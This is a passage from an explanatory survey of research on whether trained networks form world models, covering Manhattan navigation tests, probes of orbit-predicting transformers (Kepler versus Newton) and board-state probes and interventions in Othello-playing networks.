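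Both measures depend only on a system's answers. Machine B, with its enormous table of histories, would pass both perfectly, as machine A would.

A trained network gives every turn some probability, so the researchers needed a cut-off. They counted a continuation as accepted if the network gave each turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. To test compression, they took two routes to the same state, drew 30 continuations that the network accepted after one route, and checked whether it also accepted them after the other. The pair failed if the network rejected any of the 30. To test distinction, they measured *recall*, the share of the true differences between two states that the network's answers reflect, and *precision*, the share of the differences in its answers that are real.

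| Training | Next turn legal | Probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

A perfect map would score 1 on every test. The new tests clearly separate the three trained networks, which look alike on the older ones. The random-walk network distinguishes different states almost perfectly but gives inconsistent answers for half the pairs of routes that lead to the same state. The shortest-path network does badly at both. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. The noisy set is fourteen times as large as the shortest-path set and was used to train a much larger network, but that network did hardly any better than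 the shortest-path one. The random-walk network probably does better partly because random walks go down streets that no sensible route would use.

The compression score of 0.50 is less bad than it sounds, because rare errors are enough to produce it. If each continuation has forty turns, a pair has 1,200 chances to fail, so a network that was inconsistent on one turn in 1,700 would fail about half the pairs. The score also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 10 per cent, the random-walk network's compression falls to 0.16. With a cut-off of one in ten thousand, it rises to 0.79, and distinction recall is still 0.97. With a cut-off of one in a million, compression reaches 0.99, but recall drops to 0.11 because the network accepts so many illegal turns.

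Some of the errors behind the shortest-path network's low scores may reflect what it had to predict rather than what it failed to learn. A perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so by this measure it would seem to reject that turn as illegal. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, similarly argue that a network that learns from good chess games cannot tell illegal moves from bad ones. The compression test also led up to each state by random walks, which look nothing like the routes this network was trained on.

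### Forced turns

Vafa and colleagues also tested what happens when a taxi has to leave its planned route. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a randomly chosen legal turn, always making sure that the taxi could still reach its destination. A driver with a map would simply work out a new route. The percentages of valid routes were:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
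|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest-path network's routes average about 39 turns. With a 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn, about 68 per cent of routes of that length have no detour, and the network completed 69 per cent. A single detour was therefore usually enough to make a route fail. The random-walk network was trained on routes with many odd turns, and it performed well until detours replaced most of its choices. It did somewhat worse when the researchers made every detour the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With a 75 per cent chance of such a detour at each turn, only 51 per cent of its routes were valid.

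Behaviour alone exposed the failure, although evidence from inside the networks had been reassuring. A probe had identified the current intersection correctly nine times out of ten in a network that couldn't recover from one wrong turn. But the researchers found the failure only because they knew the true map, including which routes lead to the same intersection, which continuations are possible from one place but not another, and which detours still leave a route to the destination. Testing more ordinary trips would not have exposed it, because almost all the routes would have been good.

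Even when the rules are known, how many faults a test finds depends on how it searches for them. Balogh and Jelasity trained networks to play chess and had an opponent choose legal moves to provoke illegal replies. This method needs no cut-off, because one illegal reply is enough to prove a fault. Every network they trained made some illegal moves. One network, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 67 per cent of games against an opponent that moved at random, and in 97 per cent against an opponent that picked the moves most likely to draw an illegal reply. An opponent that copied Vafa and colleagues' forced turns, by always making the move the network rated least likely, drew an illegal reply in only 52 per cent of games.

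### Seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues also used seating puzzles to test eight language models of the time. Three people sit in three seats, and each statement rules out some of the six possible arrangements. The state is the set of arrangements that remain. The statements "Ann is in seat 1" and "Ben is in seat 2" leave only one arrangement. "Ben is in seat 2" and "Cal is in seat 3" leave the same one, so any further statement should be acceptable after both pairs or after neither.

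GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it passed the compression test for only 21 per cent of states. The best of the eight models, Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters, passed for 53 per cent. Distinction recall ranged from 0.18 to 0.57. The models could evidently reach the right answer without treating equivalent sets of statements alike.

These figures are out of date, since much stronger models have replaced all eight. Later work on seating puzzles doesn't provide equivalent figures for newer models. *RiddleBench* (2025) reports that seating arrangements were the hardest category for the models it covers, which often placed the first few people and then broke an earlier rule. But it scores only final answers, and GPT-4 had answered the simpler puzzles perfectly despite poor compression. Current models can also write the rules of a small game as a working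 program, as all five did in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026). A model that does this for a seating puzzle can list the remaining arrangements by running the program, whatever its activations contain.

### No map, or a faulty one?

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the map that might lie behind the routes. They collected routes from the random-walk network for 6,400 pairs of start and destination, kept every intersection in its true place and drew in the streets that the routes used. To give the network the benefit of the doubt, their program drew a real street wherever one fitted and added an invented one only when a turn matched nothing on the true map. The resulting map still had streets that left intersections in the wrong direction and streets that passed over others.

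Even a network with a perfect map would produce some false streets if it made occasional mistakes. As a control, the researchers took correct routes and randomly changed turns at the network's error rate. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the network's did, so they concluded that the network's map was incoherent. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) told the public that the model gave its directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city".

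The control rules out random errors on single turns. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the network has an excellent map but the wrong position for the taxi on it. The network would then give turns that are legal somewhere else, and a drawing of the routes could look just as strange.

Beckmann and colleagues tested this possibility by examining activations inside the same trained networks. They computed a pattern for each intersection by averaging the random-walk network's activations over many visits and subtracting the overall average. By comparing new activations with these patterns, they could identify the taxi's position almost every time.

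They then checked whether the network uses the patterns. They started with a taxi one turn away from its destination, subtracted the pattern for its actual intersection and added the pattern for another intersection next to the destination, from which a different turn would complete the trip. In 93 per cent of 200 cases, the network chose the correct turn for the new position. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it in 8 per cent of cases when the researchers used the patterns of random intersections.

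The network's activations also contain information about how the streets connect. Linear probes predicted from the activations which intersection each legal turn would lead to, and were right 89 per cent of the time, even for intersections that the researchers had left out when fitting the probes. The researchers then inserted the pattern for one intersection and gave the network a turn. In 77 per cent of cases, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other. This is evidence about relations between places, which the experiment that switched on single place cells in mice could not provide.

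A separate part of the activations works like a compass that points to the destination. When Beckmann and colleagues removed it, the network reached distant destinations 23 per cent of the time, down from 94 per cent, but more than 99 per cent of its turns were still legal.

According to Beckmann and colleagues, the errors arise because thousands of intersection patterns overlap in a fairly small space. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the pattern for the true position grows weak. The pattern for another intersection can then become stronger, and the network picks a turn that is legal at that intersection. Such situations made up 0.1 per cent of positions in routes like those used for training and 5.4 per cent in the routes used to draw the map. In the latter, they accounted for 57 per cent of the trips that left the streets.

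This also changes the meaning of the compression score, which was meant to show whether two routes to the same state produce the same internal state in the network. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of such routes. In every pair, including the 94 that failed the test, the activations at the end of both routes gave the same, correct intersection. The failures arose later, during the continuation. When the researchers kept the two routes fixed and moved the destination farther away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The score was largely measuring how well the network handles long rides.

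However, the repair was only partial. When the researchers strengthened the correct position after every turn, compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with adversarial detours rose from 63 to 72 per cent. Losing track of position explains a good part of the random-walk network's failures, but they may have other causes too.

The shortest-path network, by contrast, comes close to having no map. The same averaging method could reliably identify only 13 per cent of intersections, and the street probes were right less than a quarter of the time. The network did have a compass, accurate to about 26 degrees. A fitted probe read its position much better than the averages did, at 92 per cent, which agrees with the 2024 result. But when Beckmann and colleagues changed the activations along the probe's directions, the network chose the turn for the new position in only about a fifth of cases.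 Most of what the probe read was apparently not in a form the network used to choose its turns.

Experiments on small grids also suggest that the kind of training matters. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) trained one network to continue random walks and others to find shortest paths on grids of sixteen places. From the eighth of its twelve layers on, the random-walk network no longer needed the list of past directions, because it had already combined them into a position. The shortest-path networks depended on the list in every layer. One of them was perfect on its own task but solved only 3.6 per cent of straight trips across a slightly larger grid. The networks differed in both task and routes, so the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference.

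Repetitions of the Manhattan experiment give similar results for shortest paths. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a network with ordinary training scored 0.11 for compression and 0.21 for distinction recall, almost the same as in 2024. Training it to predict several turns at once, with an added check on its internal states, raised compression only to 0.14.

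Random walks leave more room for improvement. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the data six times instead of once. With random detours at 75 per cent of turns, their ordinary network produced valid routes 85 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent in the original study. A network that also learned to predict its own next internal state reached 95 per cent. They reported compression of 0.65 and 0.71 for the two networks, but Beckmann and colleagues got 0.52 and 0.56 when they ran the original test code on the released networks. The improvement with detours held up better than the improvement in compression.

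Vafa and colleagues could still say that the random-walk network lacks the map. By their definition, a network recovers a map only if it accepts exactly the legal sequences, so one that loses track of its position on long rides fails whatever its activations contain. But an engineer would want to know which part had failed, because the remedies differ. Beckmann and colleagues suggest training the random-walk network on more rides where it is still far from its destination late in the ride, whereas the shortest-path network would first have to learn where the streets go.

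## A network that predicts planetary orbits

There are two well-known ways to predict a planet's next position, whereas Manhattan has only one correct street map. In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained these ellipses by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun.

Suppose a planet on a circular orbit is 100 units east of its sun. One step earlier, it was 99.5 units east and 10 south. An astronomer who follows Kepler fits an ellipse to the past positions, in this case a circle with a radius of 100. The planet moved about 5.7 degrees along the circle in the last step, so the astronomer moves it another 5.7 degrees. An astronomer who follows Newton uses the planet's last movement and the sun's pull, and doesn't need the fitted curve. Without any pull, the planet would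 repeat its last movement and arrive at 100.5 east and 10 north. At this distance, the sun's pull draws it back by 1 unit during the step. Both astronomers therefore expect the planet at 99.5 east and 10 north.

Kepler's method needs enough past positions to determine the curve. Newton's needs only the present state (the planet's position and velocity, and the masses of the planet and the sun). In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that Kepler's and Newton's models worked essentially the same way on one task, but that Newton's ideas could be extended to new tasks, such as predicting the path of a cannonball.

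For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. The training sequences list the positions of the star and planets at intervals of a week or six months, but not their masses or velocities. On new solar systems, the network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the true positions (*R*² above 0.9999). Guessing that the planet stays where it is gave a mean squared error about 6,000 times larger than the network's one step ahead, and about 1,000 times larger a hundred steps ahead.

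The researchers calculated the orbits from one of Kepler's equations and left out the planets' tiny pull on one another. Every orbit in the data is therefore a perfect ellipse. A network that only fitted ellipses could predict them all, so success on more orbits of this kind can't show that a network has learned anything beyond Kepler's laws.

### Teaching the network a new task

Vafa and colleagues therefore examined how the network learns something new. A small set of examples always fits many possible rules, and a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some of these rules rather than others. If a network has learned about positions, it should prefer rules that depend on position. The *inductive bias probe* tests for this preference. For a walker on a line of five positions, it works as follows:

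1. Choose the state that the network is supposed to have learned, here the walker's position.
2. Make up a task whose answer depends only on the state, by tossing a coin for each position to decide whether its answer is 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on a hundred examples, which means training it a little further on the new task.
4. Record the copy's answers for histories that were not among the examples.
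5. Repeat all this a hundred times with new coin tosses and a fresh copy of the network.

If the walker starts at position 3, "left, right" and "right, left" both lead back there. If a network has learned about positions, then after seeing the answer for one of these histories, it should give the same answer for the other.

The probe produces two scores. Let *m*(*x*) be a fine-tuned copy's answer for history *x*, and φ(*x*) the state to which *x* leads. Over all copies and pairs of histories,

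R-IB = the chance that *m*(*x*) = *m*(*y*) when φ(*x*) = φ(*y*), and

D-IB = the chance that *m*(*x*) ≠ *m*(*y*) when φ(*x*) ≠ φ(*y*).

R-IB measures whether the network gives the same answer for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different answers for inputs with different states. A copy that gives the same answer to everything has a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB. Even a perfect learner gives different answers for only half the pairs of different states, because two coin flips match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative model would get.

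The probe could distinguish machines A and B, although their answers are identical. Someone could teach A a new task by attaching a new answer to each value of its count, so one example would determine the answer for every history with that count. In B, each row of the table would need its own new answer. But the scores also depend on how the network is fine-tuned, and two exactly equivalent networks might learn a new task differently.

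In the experiment on a line of five positions, the transformer's top prediction was always a legal move, but its R-IB was only 0.48 and its D-IB 0.68. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running state from one step to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The transformer was more likely to confuse positions that allow the same next moves, such as the three middle positions. Vafa and colleagues found the same tendency with boards in the game Othello.

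The supposed state of an orbit has six numbers: two each for the planet's position and velocity relative to the star, and one for each mass. In every task, the correct answer was a weighted sum of these numbers. Two orbits hardly ever share exactly the same state, so the researchers measured how far apart the network's answers were for each pair. They compared these distances with those from a simple model given the six numbers directly. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

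### Looking for the law of gravity

By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on the correct force at 1 per cent of the points to predict this force for the eight planets of our solar system. The correct forces all point at the sun and grow stronger as a planet comes closer, but the network predicted them poorly. A comparison model did well simply by finding the two labelled points with the most similar true states.

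The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict only the strength of the force, this time on thousands of simulated systems. They analysed its predictions with *symbolic regression*, in which a program searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran it on five samples of predictions and got five different formulas, among them

cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)) and sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁).

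Three of the five formulas don't include the distance. When the researchers ran the program on the comparison model's predictions, it returned Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from the predictions of the same fine-tuned network. If no short formula fits those predictions well, a slightly different sample can easily change which bad formula fits best. The result is therefore weak evidence that the network has several laws, though it is good evidence that the predictions follow no simple law.

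The comparison with a model that is given the true state is also somewhat unfair. That model receives the planet's mass, but the network can't infer it from a list of positions because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit. The researchers reduced this problem by including two correct forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. In principle, one correct force is enough to calculate the force anywhere else on the same orbit.

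Two other results suggest that the missing masses don't explain the failure. In the test on our solar system, the researchers rescaled the forces for each planet, so its mass made no difference. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both bodies move noticeably and their movements reveal both masses. This network also did badly on the inductive bias probe, and symbolic regression gave a force proportional to *m*₁/*e*ʳ, which is no closer to Newton's law.

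### Changing how positions enter the network

In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu and three colleagues trace part of the failure to the way the 2025 network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each about 2 million kilometres wide, and given every bin its own label, as if it were a word. The labels don't indicate that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, so the network has to learn this from the data, which is harder with more bins. In a simpler experiment with a wave, Liu and colleagues found that a network trained on little data formed a better spatial map with 128 bins than with 7,000. They concluded that the bins had given the 2025 network a poor map of space, and a network that doesn't represent which places are close together is unlikely to learn a force that depends on distance.

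They therefore gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, which caused another problem. To predict a long stretch of orbit, a network has to use its own predictions as if they were observations. Small errors then build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. Liu and colleagues prevented this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the networks to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used ordinary numbers predicted better than those that used bins, whatever the size of the training set. Without noise, ordinary numbers could do worse than bins when there was a lot of training data. This may explain why Vafa and colleagues, who had tried both, found that bins worked better.

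Even with these changes, a network that could use a hundred past positions did not turn into a Newtonian one. Liu and colleagues varied how many past positions the network could use and fitted linear probes to its activations. Some probes read the strength and direction of the force. Others read the length and width of the ellipse and a vector that points towards the planet's closest approach to the sun. The best probes had these values of *R*²:

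| Past positions available | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The typical error at an *R*² of 0.9 is ten times as large as at 0.999. Between these two extremes, a longer history made the ellipse easier to read and the force harder to read.

The network with the long history also predicted better. This makes sense if it fits a curve, because errors in a hundred positions partly cancel out. With only two positions, an error has a much larger effect. If the planet's present position in the earlier example is wrong by 1 unit, continuing its last movement makes the predicted next position wrong by 2.

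Two positions are enough for Newton's method only if the strength of the star's pull at each distance is already known. In the 2025 data, the stars had between half and five times the mass of our sun. A network would have needed at least three positions to infer the strength of a particular star's pull, so a history of two would not have fully solved the problem.

### What the probes leave open

The short-history and long-history networks make different errors, so they are not behaviourally equivalent. A transfer test could distinguish them further. Suppose a passing star knocks a planet onto a new orbit. Two steps later, the short-history network's input contains only positions on the new orbit, while nearly all the positions in the long-history network's input still lie on the old ellipse. If the long-history network fits one curve to all of them, its next predictions should be badly wrong.

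The probes are less decisive than such a test, partly because each quantity was also fairly readable in the other network. Also, a reading of 0.999 for the force fits Newton's method but doesn't prove that the network calculated a force, because a linear probe can calculate it from three successive positions. In the example at the start, the planet's successive distances east were 99.5, 100 and 99.5. Adding the first and last and subtracting twice the middle one gives −1, which is exactly the sun's pull during the step. A linear probe can therefore read the force from any layer that holds the last two positions and a good prediction of the next in linear form, even if the network found its prediction by fitting an ellipse.

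Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not intervene on the quantities the probes read. Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, did intervene, on other networks that predict physical systems, including a planet attracted by an inverse-square force. The planet's energy stays constant along its orbit and determines the length of the ellipse. A linear probe read this energy with an *R*² of 0.80. Liao and Cao then took the part of the activations that the probe read and replaced it with the same part from a different state. The network's prediction did not change in step with the difference in energy (correlation −0.02).

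A network that already has the planet's position and velocity doesn't need its energy, so this result is not very surprising. Liao and Cao also acknowledge that replacing one part of the activations can miss other copies of the same information. Still, their experiment shows that a probe can read a fact about an orbit from a part of the network that the prediction doesn't depend on. The ellipse in the long-history network could be a by-product of this kind.

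Real networks may also do something messier than either method. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 100,000 systems with a single planet. They gave some of these networks positions relative to the star, and also trained them to predict how their activations for the planet would change from one step to the next. After fine-tuning on forces, these networks' predicted force directions agreed better with the true ones. The average agreement rose from 0.34 to 0.54, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The predicted forces were still far from always pointing at the star.

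Christou and colleagues also added a second planet that exerted no pull on the first, and this disrupted the predictions. Kepler's method and Newton's would both have given the same orbit as before for the first planet. The networks had not been trained on inputs with a second planet, so they may have failed to keep the two sets of positions apart. Even so, whatever they had learned about a single orbit depended too much on the layout of the input to work after this change.

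### No structure, or a different one?

Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, argues that more than one world model can be valid. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations, and Liu counts the long-history network's Keplerian world model as valid. By contrast, *From Kepler to Newton* describes the alternative to using forces as a strategy that predicts accurately but doesn't reflect the true physical mechanism.

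By the definition used so far, a representation in terms of ellipses can preserve structure. For a single planet in a closed orbit around a star of known mass, position and velocity determine the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel. These three facts in turn determine the planet's position and velocity. Each movement of the planet through space also corresponds to one movement along the ellipse, so for this planet the elliptical representation preserves every transition that Newton's state preserves.

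In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) propose a similar standard. They call a model faithful if its internal state determines the state of the environment and its internal transitions match the environment's, as on the navigator's chart. A model of a single planet could meet both conditions by storing an ellipse and the planet's position on it.

Liu's probes show what the long-history network's activations contain at a given step, but not that the network gets from one step to the next by moving along the ellipse. Good predictions don't show that either. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested systems that learn to control simulated pendulums and other simple devices, and found that some systems controlled the devices well even though the systems' internal predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps.

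The two structures differ more clearly when a second planet does exert a pull. With Newton's method, one adds another force. The path is then no longer exactly an ellipse, so a representation limited to ellipses can't describe it correctly. In 1846 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used small irregularities in the path of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet must be, which he could not have done by fitting a better ellipse to the path. Observers found Neptune close to that spot.

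A low score on the inductive bias probe therefore can't distinguish a network with no structured representation from one whose representation has a different structure from the one being tested for. In the orbit experiments, Vafa and colleagues tested only for Newton's state, and they acknowledge that the researcher has to propose a state in advance. Liu's results don't settle what the 2025 network had learned either, because the networks with clearly readable ellipses received positions as ordinary numbers.

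The same probe could test whether the network represents orbits as ellipses, using tasks whose answers depend on an ellipse's size and shape. A network that does should learn these tasks from a few examples. To test whether it also uses the ellipse to predict, a researcher could change the activations so that the probe indicates a longer ellipse, then check whether the predicted positions move onto it.

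## A network that plays Othello: what evidence from inside adds

Researchers have done this kind of experiment on networks trained on Othello. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, which starts with discs on the four central squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and all trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, but a list of moves doesn't record when this happens.

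In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained eight-layer transformers on lists of Othello moves such as "D6, C4, E3". The networks received no board, rules or information about whose turn it was. Each learned to predict the next move, one from 20 million games of random legal moves and the other from about 112,000 games between championship players. On new games, the first network's top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network.

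To find out whether the networks had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million random games that never used one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The network still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time in games outside its training data, so it can't have relied on memorised whole games.

### Reading the board from the activations

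Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. For the network trained on random games, linear probes misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. A probe with a hidden layer misclassified 1.7 per cent when applied to the network's best layer, or about one square per board.

A probe with a hidden layer can do some computing itself, and Sutter and colleagues showed how much this can achieve when the map is unrestricted. But when Li and colleagues fitted the same kind of probe to a network with random weights, it misclassified about 25 per cent of the squares, compared with 1.7 per cent for the trained network. The difference must come from what the trained network had learned.

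The 25 per cent also means that a probe can read three quarters of the squares from a network that has learned nothing. Much of this success probably comes from the empty squares. A square is occupied as soon as its name appears in the list of moves, so a weighted sum of the input can distinguish occupied squares from empty ones. Li and colleagues' 2025 definition of a world model excludes such cases with a condition called "learned", which requires that no function as simple as the probe can read the same facts directly from the input. The colours of the discs meet this condition for linear probes, because they depend on combinations of moves.

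In some better-known results, linear probes read facts about geography from the activations of language models. But simple counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough linear model of many such facts, so Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that the language models had learned a model of geography.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes could read the board from the same network after all. Their probes classified each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Accuracy rose from 75 per cent to 99.6 per cent.

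A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let *s* be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black exactly when *s* × *t* = 1. Suppose the activations contain *s* and *t* as two separate numbers. A linear probe can read *s* directly. To read the colour, it would need a sum *as* + *bt* + *c* that is positive for a black disc and negative for a white one:

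- for black discs, *a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0, which add up to 2*c* > 0;
- for white discs, *a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0, which add up to 2*c* < 0.

No choice of weights can satisfy both. The colour is fully determined by the activations, but a linear probe can't find it.

Coding discs as "mine" or "yours" suits this task because the same rules then work for both players. But people see black and white discs, so the first researchers looked for those colours. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human categories onto a network. They imagine a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. It would represent distance non-linearly, but it would linearly represent the squared distance that appears in Newton's law of gravity. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher looked for the wrong thing, which makes its failure about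 as hard to interpret as a rat's failure to take a shortcut.

Both results come from one small network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) applies new probing methods to several language models.

### Changing the board in the activations

Even if a probe can read the board from the network's activations, the network might not use that information to choose moves. To test this, Li and colleagues took 1,000 game positions and picked one square in each. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc, then let the rest of the network run. If the altered board had eight legal moves, they compared the network's top eight predictions with those moves and counted the wrong and missing ones. The network averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention, because changing a disc changes which moves are legal, and 0.12 with it.

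Another 1,000 cases used altered boards that no legal game could produce. In these, the errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is especially good evidence that the network uses the board, because a network that worked like Machine B would have no row in its table for an impossible position.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a fixed vector in the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They could also erase a disc by pushing the activations towards "empty".

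Li and colleagues (2025) call a world model "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it in the predicted way, and "causally complete" if it alone determines the whole output. The Othello network's world model is causal, but probably not causally complete. Changing only one layer had little effect, because later layers still had access to information from before the change. In one example from Li and colleagues, the next layer restored the original disc. Both teams therefore changed several layers in a row.

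The network also seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Few squares are empty by then and many of those are legal, so simpler cues may be enough. But altering the network's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Like the rats that could find food by place or by turn, the network may have two methods that usually give the same answer.

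### The network trained on championship games

Probes could also read the board fairly well from the network trained on championship games. The best one misread 9.4 per cent of the squares, or about six per board. Vafa and colleagues gave both networks the tests they had used on the Manhattan networks. The table combines their results with those of Li and colleagues.

| Test | Random games | Championship games |
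|---|---|---|
| Top choice illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Squares misread by the best probe | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Compression | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Distinction recall | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Legal games, no forced moves | 100% | 100% |
| Legal games, 1% of moves forced | 99% | 66% |
| Legal games, 10% of moves forced | 97% | 5% |

The championship network's compression score of zero is partly misleading because, like the shortest-path network that scored low in Manhattan, it had learned to avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones. The forced moves are a fairer test, because the network only had to keep choosing legal moves. With a 1 per cent chance of a forced move at each turn, about 55 per cent of sixty-move games have none. The network completed 66 per cent of its games, so it failed to complete most of those with a forced move.

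The network made an illegal move in about one in twenty positions taken from people's games, but it made none in games where it chose the moves for both sides. Its own choices presumably kept it in positions similar to those in its training data.

A network can fail in these ways and still have a board and use it. Li and colleagues changed how each network's activations represented the squares, one square at a time, and recorded how much each change reduced the probability of the network's preferred move. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares mattered too, as expected of a network that predicts good moves. The championship network most plausibly used a board with several errors, which was good enough for ordinary expert play but not for unusual positions.

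### Many small rules

A person following a game from a list of moves would update the board after each move. The network can't do this because, as Nanda and colleagues point out, it would need a layer for each move. It has eight layers, and a game can have sixty moves.

In 2024, researchers examined individual units of the network trained on random games and concluded that it probably works out the board with many separate rules, each covering a few squares. One unit becomes active when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4. It pushes the activations towards representing B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. This is correct if the move trapped the discs on B4 and C4. But if B4 already belonged to that player, the move traps nothing along this line, and the unit may push C4 the wrong way. Other units then have to outweigh it. The network has no general version of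 this rule for similar lines elsewhere on the board.

Other units compute which moves are legal from the state of the board. Single units in three of the later layers almost perfectly matched about 75 per cent of the 1,036 disc patterns that can make a move legal. Switching off one of these units usually made little difference to the probability the network gave the corresponding move, so the network does not usually depend on any single one. Some units respond mainly to how many moves the players have made, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game.

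The researchers couldn't rule out that the network also has a more compact method. In their later paper on inductive bias, Vafa and colleagues cite this work to support their view that such networks rely on heuristics instead of a coherent world model. But the small rules explain how the network arrives at a board, while the probes and interventions concern the board itself. A board assembled from many small rules, some of them wrong, still represents the position if the network uses it to choose moves. The rules do affect how far one should trust that board, because the network might make one of its rare illegal moves in an unusual position where several rules are wrong at once.

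The 2025 definition by Li and colleagues allows for this mixture because it requires only an approximate match. They mention the Othello network as a case in which a world model exists alongside brittle heuristics and explains only part of the behaviour.

### Learning something new about the board

Vafa and colleagues also applied their inductive bias probe to Othello, using newly trained networks. Their transformer, trained on 20 million games, ranked a legal move first 99.9 per cent of the time. On the probe's tasks, which assign each board a random answer, it scored 0.70 for treating move histories that led to the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that had never seen a game of Othello scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks, so by this measure training on the games had made the network worse at telling boards apart.

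The test is narrow, because all its inputs came from 210 openings that contained the same ten moves in different orders. Vafa and colleagues chose these openings so that a network couldn't succeed just by detecting which moves had occurred. Learning a random answer for each whole board is also an odd task for a network that represents each square separately, because two boards that differ by one disc produce nearly the same activations but have different answers half the time.

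Training on Othello helped a great deal with tasks that depend on the board in a more natural way:

| Task | Trained on Othello first | Not trained on Othello |
|---|---|---|
| Which colour has more discs? | 96% | 75% |
| Has black more discs in the top half or the bottom half? | 97% | 86% |
| Does black have more discs along the edge? | 99.6% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues point out that networks with better inductive bias scores also tended to do better on these three tasks, so the scores aren't meaningless. But a network can score low for random answers and still use something it learned from the games to answer new questions about discs, as the transformer clearly did.

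In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained their networks further to report the whole board. Networks of a type called Mamba often got some discs wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the true one. For example, suppose a row begins with an empty square, followed by two of the opponent's discs and one of mine. I can move to the empty square. If a network mistakes the second of the opponent's discs for mine, the move is still legal, because the first would still be trapped between two of mine.

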